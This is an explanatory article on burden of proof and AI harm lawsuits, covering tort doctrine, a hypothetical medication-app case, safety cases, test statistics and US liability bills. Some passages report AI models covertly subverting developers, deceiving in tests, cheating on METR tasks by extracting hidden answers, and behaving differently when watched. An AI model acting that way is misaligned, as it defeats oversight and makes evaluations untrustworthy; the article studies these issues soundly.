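# Burden of proof and trade secrets in lawsuits over AI harm

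## What must a person harmed by an AI system prove, and who holds the evidence?

The burden of proof is the duty to establish the facts in a lawsuit, and the side that carries it loses if the facts stay unclear. This burden is hard for a person harmed by an artificial intelligence (AI) system to meet, because the company that built the system normally holds nearly all the evidence about why it went wrong. That evidence includes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves), the training data, safety test results and logs of what the system did. Companies guard much of it as trade secrets, meaning information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. An injured person may therefore need evidence that the company owns and does not want to disclose.

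OpenAI faces a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress and a public nuisance, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Patients have also sued health insurers, claiming that AI systems wrongly denied care their doctors had recommended. Congress has passed no general statute on AI liability, so US judges decide these cases mostly under tort law, the largely judge-made law on compensation for harm.

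### The two burdens

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence on a point for the court to consider it. If a party fails, the judge decides the point as a matter of law and the jury never weighs it, as vLex's *Section 6 Persuasion and Production* explains. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court, and the party with this burden loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. A claimant usually starts with both burdens. The journal of the State Bar of Michigan gives the traditional reason, which is that a person who sues is "disturbing the natural order of things", so the person who alleges a fact should suffer for failing to prove it.

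In most civil cases the claimant must prove their case by what US lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence, which vLex's *Burden of Proof* defines as "more likely than not". This standard is much easier to meet than the criminal one, but a good claim can still fail to meet it. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that a software fault caused an accident, with the other 55 per cent spread over four other explanations. The claimant loses, even though the software fault is the most likely single cause.

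Courts and legislatures can ease the plaintiff's burden of proof in several ways, which people often confuse. California's *Evidence Code section 600*, as reproduced by Public.Law, defines an inference as a conclusion that a judge or jury may reasonably draw from other facts, and a presumption as an assumption that the law requires them to make. A presumption is rebuttable if the opponent can disprove the presumed fact.

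Justia's *2009 California Evidence Code* (2009) divides rebuttable presumptions into two kinds that differ a good deal in strength. The weaker kind affects the burden of producing evidence. Once the opponent introduces evidence that could support the opposite finding, the jury weighs all the evidence "without regard to the presumption", in the words of section 604 in FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code* (2026). The stronger kind affects the burden of proof, so the opponent must convince the court that the presumed fact is false.

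A reversed burden makes the defendant disprove fault, defect or causation, which the claimant would normally have to prove. If a developer failed to keep its logs, an inference would allow the jury to conclude that the logs would have hurt the developer, but would not require it to. Under a rebuttable presumption triggered by missing logs, the court must treat the system as defective until the developer rebuts the presumption. Under a reversed burden, the developer would have to prove that the system was sound whether or not it had kept logs. The EU has chosen presumptions for its new product liability rules, which member states must apply from December 2026.

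### Three routes to compensation

| Route | What the claimant must prove | What the claimant need not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and so caused the harm | That the product itself had a defect |
| Design defect | The design was defective, and the defect caused the harm | Which employee was careless, or how |
| Strict liability | The rule covers this activity or product, and it caused the harm (in product cases, through a defect) | Carelessness |

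In a negligence case, the court asks which precautions a reasonably careful company would have taken. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) lists the usual considerations: how foreseeable the risk was, how serious the possible harm was, and how burdensome the safeguards would have been. A claimant typically picks one safeguard the company left out and argues that the harm it would have prevented outweighed the burden of adopting it.

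Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove that the defendant was careless. In the textbook case, a contractor who uses dynamite must pay for the damage however carefully the crew worked. But the owner of a cracked wall must still prove that the blast cracked it, rather than last year's frost. Proposals to make AI developers strictly liable would still require claimants to prove causation, which may be harder than proving carelessness in cases involving AI systems.

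Design defect claims fall somewhere between the two, and lawyers disagree about where. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in 2015 that people injured by products they buy can generally rely on strict liability and "do not need to show negligence". *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2019) called this a common mistake. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, an influential summary of US tort law, a design defect depends on whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Most states use similar tests, and showing that a better design was reasonable comes very close to proving carelessness. Casey accepts that liability is strict for manufacturing defects, where one unit leaves the factory faulty, but software copies rarely go wrong in that way. Under EU law, the test is instead the safety that the public at large is entitled to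 expect.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a company sells a phone app that answers questions about prescriptions. The app runs on a general-purpose language model from a larger developer. A woman who takes a blood thinner misses her evening tablet and asks the app what to do. It tells her to take two the next evening, although the leaflet in the box warns against this. She doubles the dose, starts to bleed and is admitted to hospital.

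She can prove some of this herself with the leaflet, her hospital records and perhaps the conversation on her phone. The app company has its own logs, the standing instructions it gives the model before each conversation, and any tests it ran before launch. The model developer has the weights, the training data, its evaluations (tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) and the record of which model version produced her answers that night.

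To prove negligence, her lawyers would need to find out what each company knew and when. The most useful documents are the evaluations, which may show whether anyone tested questions about missed doses, how often the model got them wrong, and whether the company launched anyway. Earlier complaints from users matter for the same reason. She must also show that the carelessness caused her injury. If she argues that the app should have sent dosing questions to a pharmacist, she must show that this safeguard would have caught her question, and for that she needs the log of what she typed and the instructions in force at the time. Training data probably matters less for a negligence claim, unless the company knew that it contained bad medical advice.

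*Design defect.* The plaintiff claims that the system itself was badly designed. An expert would want to put her exact question to the version that answered it, then to a different design, such as one with a filter on dosing answers. One rerun would show little, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and the same question can produce a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. The expert would need hundreds or thousands of runs to estimate how often each design fails. Running the test requires the weights or some other access to the old version, although reading the weights would be close to useless, since they are billions of unlabeled numbers. Developers also replace models often, and a test on the current version may reveal nothing about the one she used. If she blames the training data, for example because it contained outdated dosing tables, she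 needs that too.

*Strict liability.* If a strict rule covered the app, she could leave out the evaluations and the companies' internal messages. She would still need the logs to show that the app gave the advice, and the hospital records to show that the extra tablet caused the bleeding. The companies could reply that she had already decided to double the dose, or that another drug caused the bleeding. If they claimed that the screenshot was forged, the version record would become relevant again. If the strict rule applied only to defective products, she would again have to prove the defect and get the evidence for it.

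In the US, the plaintiff can demand much of this evidence in discovery, the pre-trial stage in which each side can require documents, data and testimony from the other. Courts have ordered AI companies to hand over logs. But the plaintiff has to know what to ask for, pay an expert to interpret it, and sue while the old version of the system still exists.

### How hard is proof with full access?

The most detailed analysis of such cases is *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It describes three hypothetical accidents, lists the possible causes of each, and examines what an expert witness would have to establish. It assumes the best case for the victim, in which the defendant cooperates and provides documentation, training data and logs.

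In the paper's opening example, an autonomous street-cleaning robot hits a baby stroller parked in front of an advertising banner with similar colours. The vision system may have mistaken the stroller for part of the banner, or a recent update may have made the robot ignore obstacles it was unsure about. Vandals may have put stickers on the banner to confuse the robot, or an attacker may have jammed its sensors or broken into its controls. The operator may also have failed to install a fix. To tell these causes apart, an expert would check whether the stroller appeared in the robot's list of detected objects, whether the raw sensor data looked normal, and how the failed detection related to the decision to keep moving. These checks could produce a plausible case, but they would not rule out that the stroller's brake was off and it rolled into the robot.

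In the second accident, a child runs towards a delivery drone as it lands, and the drone hits the child and then crashes into a parked car. If the drone detected the child, the expert must explain why it did not abort the landing, and needs its height, rotor speeds, planned path and wind readings to do so. This analysis assumes that the drone's software has separate stages that someone can inspect. If a single model turns camera images directly into rotor commands, there may be no list of detected objects to check.

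The third case concerns a classroom robot for autistic children that adapts to each child. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe three scenarios: the robot fails to perceive a child with darker skin and strikes the child, the robot strikes an autistic child who moves unexpectedly, and a child who uses the robot daily becomes psychologically dependent on it. The claimant might have to prove bias in the perception system, or show how far the robot's behaviour had drifted through adaptation and whether its maker could have foreseen the drift. For the dependency claim, the expert would need records of months of interaction.

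The study also notes that a manufacturer might show in its defence that the same robot would have stopped in almost the same scene with slightly different lighting. A layperson may take this as proof that the robot was sound, though it could equally show that the robot was unreliable. Fernández Llorca and colleagues concluded that lawmakers should ease the burden of proof on victims.

Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because the scenarios are thought experiments that the team selected for features that make proof difficult, such as opacity and a high degree of autonomy. They also left out purely software-based cases, so the medication assistant falls outside the study. Its plain-text output helps the claimant, because a judge can read that it recommended two tablets without needing an expert. Finding out why it did so is as hard as anything in the study. How much a claimant needs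 that explanation depends on what a court will infer without it.

### Inferring fault from the accident

Calo told Axios in 2026 that he doubts US judges would hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least as long as judges regard the technology as useful to society. Claimants would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, though nobody has settled what reasonable AI safety practice is. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University whom Axios also interviewed, thinks courts can often decide cases without examining the system's inner workings. If an autonomous car runs a red light, she argues, a court may infer fault from that alone, "without requiring granular access to the underlying data."

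Calo and Lior can both be right, since Calo is describing what a claimant must prove and Lior how she might prove it. Lior relies on the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". In the English case *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, who had no evidence of what had happened inside. The court held that the accident was itself evidence of negligence, because barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses when people handle them carefully. The Restatement has a version for products. A court may, but need not, infer a defect if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from one and was not caused solely by something else. The burden of persuasion stays with the claimant. Canada's Supreme Court has declared *res ipsa loquitur* expired.

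Casey compares an opaque algorithm to the closed warehouse. He points to California, where companies reported at least 120 accidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2014 and September 2018, 86 of them while the car was driving itself. Investigators assigned blame in every one, mostly from sensor recordings and without reading any code. This is encouraging, but it is limited evidence that recordings can reveal machine error, because the system was at fault in only two of the 86. Investigators mostly used the recordings to clear the car and blame a human driver.

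US court rulings point both ways:

- In litigation over Toyota cars that allegedly accelerated on their own, Selna (2013), in *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing*, let a design-defect claim go to trial. Casey reads the litigation as proof that claimants need not find the faulty line of code. But the judge threw out the negligence claim, as Claims Journal (2013) reported, so the ruling is better support for inferring a defect than for inferring carelessness.
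- In *Hill v. Kia*, about a car that suddenly sped up to 90 miles per hour, a federal appeals court accepted that circumstantial evidence could support an inference of an unspecified defect, according to the law blog Product Law Perspective.
- In *Coates v. Ford*, about an airbag, the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, refused the inference. The airbag system had survived the crash, and the claimant's side never carried out the further tests that her own expert had recommended.

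*Coates* could cause problems for claimants in AI cases. A court usually allows the inference because the product is lost or ruined through no fault of the claimant. An archived model version is not lost or ruined, but the claimant can examine it only if the developer or a judge lets her. If she gets access and her expert finds nothing definite, that may weaken her argument for an inference.

For the medication assistant, the leaflet is the equivalent of the red light, a public rule that the answer plainly broke, and a judge can see that without the weights. The companies would reply that even a carefully built language model gives some wrong answers, so one wrong answer does not suggest carelessness the way a falling barrel does. That reply is weaker if the makers knew about the errors and sold the app for dosing questions anyway. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, makes a related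 argument about foreseeability: nobody could have predicted this particular sentence, but a court should ask whether the company could have predicted harm of this general type. The inference is also less helpful when there are two defendants, because it suggests only that someone was at fault, and the app company and the model developer can each blame the other.

Lior is more cautious about causation. In the Drexel News Blog's *Q+A* (2025), she said that opacity makes it difficult to link a system's behaviour to the harm, which makes negligence claims especially challenging. She added that most AI injury disputes settle before a judge rules, leaving no consensus on which liability rule applies. So there is little case law to show how often an inference would be enough. Where a court allows one, it gets the claimant past the burden of production, and the developer will then answer with its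 own records. If those include ten thousand dosing questions that the model answered correctly, the claimant will need to see how the developer chose the questions and which version it tested.

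## Can a developer prove that an AI system is safe?

Ten thousand correct answers to dosing questions would help the companies in the medication case, but how much those answers prove depends on what "safe" means. People who ask developers to prove that a system is safe may mean any of four things, and each requires different evidence.

Some people use "prove" to mean showing with certainty that the system will never cause the harm in question. Testing cannot show this, because there is always an input that nobody has tried. Certainty would require a mathematical proof covering every possible input, and researchers have such proofs only for narrow properties, such as that a slight change to the input leaves the output the same. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) found few formal guarantees of safety for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. A proof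 would be especially difficult for dosing advice, because someone would first have to define a dangerous answer in mathematical terms.

Others mean that the risk is below a stated threshold. Showing this requires a number, a unit such as "per question" or "per year", and evidence that the true rate is lower. Nuclear power is the usual model. US reactor designs must be shown to have an expected frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 years, as Wasil and colleagues note. Engineers can estimate this frequency from the known failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. A language model has no comparable parts, so its developer has to rely mostly on tests of the whole model.

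The negligence standard, reasonable care, concerns the company's conduct, so the evidence is the internal record that the patient's lawyers would look for in the medication case. Whether a system injured someone does not by itself show whether the company was careful.

Finally, "safe" can mean that the company complies with a law or a technical standard, which it shows with documents, audits and certificates. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under California's and the EU's rules for the most capable systems. It draws on standards including ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. An organisation could fully meet a management standard without knowing how often its model recommends a double dose of a medicine.

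A company that proves it took reasonable care defeats a negligence claim, but the same proof is no defence to strict liability. Lawmakers decide how following safety rules affects a company's liability. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in November 2026 that companies should remain liable in tort even when they follow new safety rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

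### A burden before release

In a lawsuit, proof becomes an issue only after someone claims to have been harmed. Researchers worried about AI catastrophes wanted developers to bear the burden of proof earlier, before they train or release a model. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed prohibiting AI development above a certain threshold of computing power unless the developer presents affirmative evidence of safety. It cited fields such as nuclear safety and biosafety, where anyone who wants to run a dangerous experiment must first show that the risk is acceptable.

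Wasil and colleagues developed the idea a year later under the name "affirmative safety". A developer would have to show that its activities keep certain risks below thresholds that a regulator sets, and a lack of clear evidence of danger would not be enough. Their sample thresholds, offered only as illustrations, include 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for a widespread loss of human control over AI, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They did not specify a period for these numbers, and the risk allowed would differ greatly depending on whether 1 in 100,000 applied to each year, each model or the whole industry.

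In a 2024 paper, Wasil and colleagues sort technical evidence into behavioural evidence (from a model's outputs), cognitive evidence (from its internals) and developmental evidence (from how the developer trained it). One proposed test of cognitive evidence uses two models with identical outputs, one that follows instructions and one that does so only when it infers that someone is paying attention. The developer has to tell them apart using only their internals. At the time, Wasil and colleagues knew of no research on model internals that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety. They would also examine the company itself, including how it protects the weights from theft and plans for emergencies.

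By late 2026 the largest developers had publicly accepted much of this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, rules out deploying a model with "High" capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" its risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the same wording for the model's biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wrote that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but can make them very small (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Both companies have in effect adopted the threshold meaning, though without the number that Wasil and colleagues wanted a regulator to set.

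OpenAI and Anthropic also asked for rules that would bind their competitors. On 30 November, OpenAI called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* reports that Amodei asked the same day for legislation to stop companies from training or deploying increasingly capable systems unless they meet corresponding safety standards.

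In the US, developers currently take on the burden of proving safety largely voluntarily, and they decide for themselves whether they have met it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. In a lawsuit, by contrast, a judge or jury decides whether the party with the burden of proof has met it.

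### Taking a safety case apart

The usual format for this kind of proof is a safety case, which the aviation and nuclear industries already use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes it as an organised report that explains, with evidence, why a system is "safe enough" for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly refers to a system that is "acceptably safe" to deploy in a given context. Neither definition requires certainty, but both limit the conclusion to a particular use, so a safety case for pharmacists using the dosing app would not cover a patient using it alone at night.

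A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. All three are visible in an assessment that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, agreed with OpenAI in November 2026. Its subject is whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims that Apollo will assess:

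- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
- Strong evaluations and adversarial testing do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

OpenAI has agreed to supply models and training checkpoints (saved versions from partway through training), relevant training data, evaluation results, records of its interventions in training, its monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. The training records are mainly relevant to the first claim and the evaluation results to the second. The behaviour flagged during internal use is relevant to the third.

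A reader can easily overlook the argument. A log that shows no attempted subversion supports the third claim only if the log would have recorded an attempt, which is the fourth claim. The second claim also depends on the fourth, because a test cannot reveal what the tester cannot detect. An opposing expert would start with the fourth claim, because if it fails, the second and third lose most of their support, however many logs and test results OpenAI hands over.

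OpenAI describes Apollo's assessments as complementing its own safety cases, so Apollo's work is an outside check rather than a complete safety case. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The public may therefore see the claims and the argument without all the evidence.

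OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, said that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial, error and reward) continues. The same day, the company scrapped the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had shown more deception in tests than its predecessor. The documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star". It doubted that the arguments could be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. By 18 November, OpenAI counted safety cases among the processes it had introduced, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

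According to Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines require another member of staff to look for flaws in OpenAI's case and write a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI would also keep unalterable records of what its agents do in training, testing and internal use. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the list of measures would be a great improvement, but he doubted that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

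These papers would help a claimant. A dissenting report that predicted the accident, for example, would be very strong evidence of what the company knew.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a developer runs *n* tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 per cent. It is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher rate, the developer would have seen at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time.

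| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The ten thousand correct dosing answers are thus compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, if patients asked the app a million such questions in a year, 300 of the answers could be dangerous. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one test fails.

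A civil court requires less than 95 per cent confidence. If it started with no view about the failure rate and wanted to know only whether the rate was more likely than not to be below one in a million, roughly 700,000 tests without a failure would be enough. Running that many questions through a language model is feasible. Grading the answers is harder, and a grader that catches only half of the dangerous ones doubles the upper bound on the failure rate, to 6/*n*.

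All of this assumes that the tests are independent and represent real use. AI tests often meet neither condition. Developers commonly produce large test sets by varying a smaller number of questions. If ten thousand dosing questions are variations on 50 templates, and the model tends to get a whole template right or wrong, the developer has something closer to 50 independent tests. The upper bound is then about 6 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent.

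Representativeness is the harder condition to meet. Patients misspell drug names, leave out their age, write in other languages and ask about a missed tablet at the end of a long conversation about something else. Some users search for inputs that break the safeguards, and the average failure rate is a poor guide to the risk from them because they can reuse one input that works. The developer may also have changed the model since the test. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even a large and varied set of questions may not show how they behave in ordinary use.

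These problems are manageable for some harms. The app company could draw questions at random from its own logs and have pharmacists grade the answers. The 3/*n* rule would then give a fair estimate for that version of the model and that group of users. This works because dosing questions are common and a pharmacist can recognise a wrong answer. No developer can do the same for the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Showing a risk below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 trials without that harm, and each trial would be a whole deployment of the model.

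For such risks, developers often argue instead that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm, but capability is also difficult to measure. In June, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model frequently cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours) when it discarded those attempts. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

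METR still concluded that the model fell short of the *Preparedness Framework*'s "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable way to reach a judgement, and it resembles a safety case more than a statistical proof. It also relies partly on evidence from the company being evaluated. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the publication, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

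### Would a duty to prove safety ban AI development?

Critics object that nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe, so a law that forbids development without such proof forbids development altogether. Some supporters of such laws agree that nobody knows how. Miotti and Wasil wrote in 2023 that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a single joint project to build highly advanced AI strictly follow an affirmative safety standard, but accepts that watertight safety cases may be impossible before training. Part of the difficulty is that the most direct evidence about a model comes from testing it, which a developer can do only after some training.

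The objection is correct if the law demands certainty, but the law could instead set a threshold, such as a failure rate below one in 100,000 dosing questions. A developer could meet or miss that threshold, and the rule would ban only the systems that missed it. The circularity is also less serious if the developer proceeds in stages and uses evidence from each stage to justify the next. OpenAI says it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

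Setting a risk threshold is a much weaker answer for catastrophic risks. A regulator can write a maximum risk of 1 in 100,000 into a rule, but if no test can confirm that a system meets it, officials will have to judge the developer's argument instead. They may settle for whatever is easy to document. Developers might then submit enormous files that only large companies can afford to prepare, or prove some narrow property with little bearing on the risk.

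Supporters of the other reply accept this consequence. They think nobody should build a system until somebody can show that it will stay under human control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

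Recent events suggest that a single company can pause training, at least briefly. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In September it halted training of its most capable models, and it resumed on 1 October with additional safeguards, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Later that month METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI had decided for itself when the evidence was good enough, and it cited the competitive disadvantage of stopping as a reason for common standards. A pause that lasted until outsiders were satisfied could be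 much longer, and rivals in other countries might not observe it.

The objection has less force against a reversed burden in a lawsuit. Such a rule matters only once someone is hurt and sues, so a company could still release a system without proof of safety. In the medication case, the companies would have to account for one answer to one patient, a far smaller task than proving the model safe for everyone. Large enough damages could still keep a product off the market, and a small developer might be unable to get insurance for a risk that nobody can estimate.

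## Which bills would move the burden of proof onto developers, and which would shield them?

Among the US bills compared here, those that favour claimants would make an AI developer keep its records, make it prove one disputed fact, or remove one of the things the claimant must prove. None would make the developer disprove negligence or a defect in every case. Other bills would give the developer a safe harbour, meaning a presumption in its favour or immunity from liability if it tests its models and publishes information about them. California's SB 813 began as a safe harbour bill, but lawmakers removed that protection before it became law in September 2026.

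### A duty to keep the evidence

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns against the risks of powerful AI, promoted two model bills, which are drafts that any state legislator can introduce. Its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would make the most capable general-purpose models "products" under a state's existing product liability law. Courts are unsure whether they already are, according to the institute's two-page summary, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026). A claimant who fails to show that a model is a product usually has to prove negligence. The bill would also stop a developer from arguing that its model acted on its own. California enacted a similar ban in October 2025, but a defendant there may still bring evidence on causation and foreseeability, according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *AB 316*.

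Under the bill, the claimant would still have to prove a defect. In deciding this, the court would consider whether people could realistically have stopped the model, whether the developer had reasonable safety protocols, and whether its testing before release was thorough and independent enough. Complying with regulations or industry standards would not by itself defeat a claim.

For at least six years after releasing a model, the developer would have to keep test results, incident reports, logs of the model's behaviour and records of who could override it or shut it down. If the developer failed to produce the records for the relevant period, the court could draw an adverse inference, a conclusion against a party that withheld, lost or never kept evidence. In the medication case, if the developer had no test results for dosing questions, the court could infer that its testing was inadequate.

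The court may decline to draw this inference, because it is not a presumption. The bill's list of records also omits the model, so the patient's expert might have no old version to test. The six years appear to run from release rather than from the injury. If a company kept a model in service for five years, it could delete the log of a conversation from the final month of service about a year after the conversation took place.

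The burden of persuasion moves to the developer on only one question, whether someone else changed the model. The developer counts as the manufacturer unless it proves, by a preponderance of the evidence, that a third party substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and writing instructions for the model do not count as substantial alterations. This would help the patient in the medication case, where the app company and the model developer could each blame the other. If the evidence about the app company's changes were evenly balanced, the model developer would lose on that question.

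The patient could also recover her whole loss from either company if its conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to attach liability. The two companies would then divide the cost between them. Under the bill's text, distributors and deployers are liable as well as developers, and a startup that ran the medication app would be a deployer. This is hard to reconcile with the institute's summary, which says that liability "only falls on frontier AI developers" and not on startups, but also lists this shared liability among the key provisions.

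The institute justifies these rules by arguing that frontier developers have "functionally exclusive access" to the design choices, training data and test results. This argument is good for a model that the developer runs on its own servers, where it can see most of what customers change, but weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download. That developer would have to prove what a stranger did on a private computer, and the exception does not cover changes it should have known the release would enable. Stripping out safety training is a well-known use of downloaded weights, so the developer could rarely rely on the exception. Supporters can answer that the developer chose to publish the weights. Keeping logs for six years also puts users' privacy at risk, because the logs of a medication app contain a lot of health information.

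### Strict liability for catastrophes

The companion bill would remove the need to prove a defect. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a developer would be strictly liable if its frontier model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. The bill compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives. Calo doubted that judges would take this step towards strict liability on their own.

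The argument for the bill is that "victims can't prove what they can't see." Fernández Llorca and colleagues' accident scenarios partly support this, but they also suggest that even an expert with full access might be unable to identify the cause. Removing the requirement to prove a defect would therefore help some victims more than any disclosure order could.

Plaintiffs would still have to prove causation, and the evidence for it can be just as hidden. Suppose an attacker makes a pathogen with help from a language model. The victims would need to show that this model contributed to the attack, though not how its safeguards failed. The best evidence would be the attacker's conversations with the model, which the developer may hold. The institute's list of key provisions does not include a duty to keep those conversations.

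Claimants would also have to prove the size of the catastrophe. The bill counts harm "per event or over any 12-month period", so a hundred deaths from bad dosing advice over a year could qualify, as could a single explosion that killed a hundred people. But each family would have to prove that the same model had caused 99 other deaths, and the developer would be more likely than any family to know about those cases. The patient in the medication example, who survived, would get nothing under this bill unless hundreds of others had also suffered serious injuries.

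Critics can object that a developer would pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Supporters want this, because a company that must pay for all the damage has a reason to delay a release when its precautions are not good enough. Open weights are again the harder case. A developer that published them would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any derivative model. A contractor who uses dynamite decides when to light the fuse, but a developer cannot control a downloadable model after release. Few companies would publish powerful weights on those terms, and critics and supporters would disagree about whether that was a loss.

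In 2023 the institute wanted a broader rule in Europe. Responding to an EU proposal that the European Commission later withdrew, *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (Fernandez, 2023) recommended strict liability for general-purpose systems trained with more than 10²³ computing operations, and did not limit it to catastrophes. Fernandez argued that judges could not easily decide how much care was enough, because there were no accepted standards and even machine-learning experts struggled to explain why a system produced a particular output. The 2026 bill sets its computation threshold a thousand times higher and covers only catastrophic harm.

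For narrower high-risk systems, the 2023 paper proposed a true reversal of the burden of proof, under which the provider would be at fault unless it proved that it had taken the required care or that its system's output had not caused the damage. But the paper's formal recommendation is to reverse the burden "when there is non-compliance with the AI Act safety requirements". Under the general version, a job applicant wrongly rejected by a recruitment system could leave it to the company to show that it had been careful, whereas under the recommendation she would first have to show that the company had broken a safety rule, and the evidence for that is in the company's files.

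### Inferring a defect under federal law

U.S. Congress' *S. 2937* (2025), the AI LEAD Act, would create a federal right to sue AI developers. Senator Dick Durbin introduced it in September 2025. It covers AI systems generally, so the patient could use it even if the model behind her app didn't count as frontier. She could claim that the developer designed the system carelessly, failed to give adequate warnings, broke an express promise, or sold the system in an unreasonably dangerous condition. She would have to prove any of these claims by a preponderance of the evidence.

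The bill keeps the usual requirement that a claimant alleging a defective design show a reasonable alternative design, with two exceptions. She need not show one if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". She may also rely on an inference of a defect, without proving a specific one, under almost the same test as the Restatement's.

The bill would therefore do little for claimants in states whose courts already accept that inference. It would help by making the inference available in every federal case about AI, but it would not settle whether one wrong answer about a tablet is enough to suggest a defect. Oddly, the bill puts the inference in the claim for careless design, where claimants could use it to show a defect but not carelessness. The strict liability claim, in which a defect is most of what the claimant must prove, has no such clause of its own.

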